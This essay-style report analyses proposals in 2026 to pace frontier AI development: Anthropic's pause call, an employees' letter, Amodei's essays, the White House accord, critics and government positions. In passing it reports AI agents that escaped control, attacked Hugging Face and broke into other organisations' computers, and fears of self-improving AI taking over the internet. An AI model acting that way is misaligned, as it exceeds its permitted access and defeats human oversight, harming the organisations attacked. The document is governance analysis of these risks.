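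In June Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), the company warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. It had confidentially filed for a share sale a week earlier, and Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected it of stirring up excitement.

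Others thought the idea could not work. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" because of Elon Musk rather than China, saying Musk would never slow down. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a brake on development would work. Three months later, Musk responded favourably to a more detailed proposal from Amodei. Giansiracusa's view would not have predicted this, though approving of a slowdown commits Musk to much less than joining one.

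The American government has delayed some releases. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. This shows that a government can make leading companies wait. However, the restrictions followed few published rules, and a company can keep using a model for its own research while customers wait.

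### The employees' letter

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter later passed 1,300 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not say when anyone should use those tools to slow down.

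That modest wording made the letter easier to sign. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and their companies endorsed it within hours. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces OpenAI's endorsement, which placed the need to pace development "at some point in the future". Some signers had doubts. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The researcher John Schulman wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

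Many signers agreed on the problem but not on a remedy. They accepted that no company could risk stepping back alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes. In the same week, Sam Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

By early September Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some training. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter, although both companies had recently dealt with AI agents that got out of control, which gave them another reason to stop. A popular commentator known as Roon hoped that the next pause would be proactive. Stopping before an accident takes more discipline, but it is the only kind of pause that would help if the accident could kill everyone.

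### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why he had come to think that risk prevention could not keep up. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

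He did not propose to halt training. Companies would take enough time to make each generation of models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
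3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, where they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help because some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023. The models of that time were not very good at acting as agents or deceiving people, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the behaviour that worries researchers, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

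How much a delay would reduce the risk depends on how fast safety research progresses. A 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is still about 16 percent after two more years, while one that halves each year is down to 5 percent. Amodei's claim therefore holds only if safety research goes much faster than in most of the earlier examples. His argument about better models to study is a reason to think it might, but not a measurement of the rate.

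### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support for pacing. According to Fudenberg and Koh, critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing development.

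Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August, after David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused him of wanting a government licensing office for AI. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic supported exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or applied only to the most capable models.

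Such exemptions protect small companies from paperwork, but they do not fully answer the objection. In his essay, Amodei promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leading company would therefore stay ahead, and a rival might lose its chance to overtake it. Preserving companies' relative positions also makes a common rule acceptable to them, as in Gan's model, where nobody's chance of winning changes. A rule that removed the leader's advantage would face the resistance that pacing is meant to avoid.

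The critics have found a real drawback of pacing, but it is a stronger argument against letting the leading developers write the rules than against having rules. A regulator could limit the development speed of the most advanced models and let others catch up. That would reduce the leaders' advantage, but it would also bring more developers to the frontier, which is a danger in most models of development races.

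The Toda Peace Institute objects instead that risks on the scale Amodei describes are too large for a coalition of democracies to govern, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks should help set the standards. It wants the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability, drawing on experience with arms control. That experience includes the Baruch Plan, and the institute's proposal would face the same difficulty if a powerful state refused to let an international body restrict its systems.

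### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI build AI models, and Nvidia makes the chips most of them use. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

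The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although it includes an acknowledgment that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

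If the companies keep their word, the audits could catch careless mistakes and make it harder for executives to ignore warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. A board committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them.

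The accord does much less about racing. Gan does not expect it to slow anyone down, because it has no penalties and no limit on speed. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a good result would not by itself reassure a rival. Gan contrasts the accord with an AI Futures Project scenario in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The forecasters think this would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, though that figure is a guess about one scenario. The accord has no such cap, so there is no level of risk at which a company has to stop.

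*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

### The case against Anthropic and its answer

On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the pause commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a slowdown.

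The accusation of inconsistency is fair but incomplete. Criticizing the company that talks most about the danger could also lead its rivals to say less about it. Critics would do more to encourage restraint by applying the same standard to every leading developer.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Ten months earlier, Amodei had said that he would prefer a pause if everyone joined. The two statements are compatible if he expects that authoritarian states would never join, which is the first reason he gives against a pause. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would apply even to a pause that everyone kept.

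The essay proposes that American law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the rules could still be held liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He is more critical of Anthropic's wider strategy, which is to lead the industry and draw others towards its safety practices. He considers those practices "woefully inadequate", and argues that a company that leads by racing to superintelligence also draws others into the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

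Anthropic also slowed itself a little. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which suggests that Anthropic would accept a wait roughly four to six times as long if its rivals had to match it.

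Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have thought the company was giving up much. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but the delays are short compared with the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. They could matter more when progress is fastest. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the advance from automated coding to superhuman research takes about three months. A wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model would take up much of that time, while a 14-day wait would take up little of it.

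### What governments have said

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

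The G20 includes the United States and China, so the talks would bring together the two governments whose agreement matters most. None of the four subjects is a limit on the speed of development, which may make the compact easier to sign, as the July letter's wording did for the companies. Shared incident reports could help governments judge the danger in similar ways. By early December, the compact was still a plan for negotiations, with no agreed text.

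The American government has mostly opposed binding rules. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing of the accord, the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump has since said that he does not mind guardrails as long as they do not leave the country far behind China. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

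China's government talks more readily about regulation. In November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements weaken the claim that Chinese leaders have never considered the danger, but neither offers to slow development if the United States does the same.

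The one practical arrangement between the United States and China is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House has taken steps to set up. Amodei welcomes those steps, but he also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China while it seeks cooperation on safety. The controls might preserve enough of an American lead to make a slowdown feasible, but China could reasonably see them as an attempt to win and be less willing to believe that the United States intends to slow down.

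### What each kind of restraint asks of rivals

The proposals of 2026 differ in how much they depend on other developers and in who would notice a breach.

| Kind of restraint | What rivals must do | Who could verify it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | Nothing | Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Conditional promise | Hold back at the same time | Every developer, by observing the others | The statements at Davos |
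| Audits | Adopt similar safety controls, at any speed | An auditor reporting to the company's board | The White House accord |
| Common rule | Obey the same limit on speed or risk | A regulator with access to every developer | The proposed 60 to 90 days |

Unilateral restraint can begin soonest, but in Gan's model it achieves far less than a common rule. A conditional promise requires no sacrifice until someone can confirm that its condition holds, so the executives at Davos could make theirs freely. A common rule could achieve the most, but it needs inspection and penalties.

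Embedded evaluators could make all four kinds more credible. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. The 14-day wait could be hard to check from outside, because a data centre training a new model may look much like one serving customers. An evaluator with an employee's access could see when a model was finished and which jobs it was running. They would still need a definition of "improving the next model", since an engineer might ask the new system to fix one line of a training program or to redesign all of it.

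The evaluators would also need to be free to report what they found. If a company could fire them or veto their reports, its rivals would have little reason to trust a favourable report. A law could protect the evaluators and require every American developer to grant the same access, so that each company would have some assurance about the others.

That assurance would not extend abroad. No American evaluator works inside a Chinese developer, and neither government has offered the other such access. The Baruch Plan's inspectors would have looked for mines and large plants, which are hard to hide. Governments could similarly look for large data centres and count some of the chips in them, but they could not tell from the chips' location what the chips are computing. An incident hotline does not solve this problem, because each government would learn only what the other chose to report.
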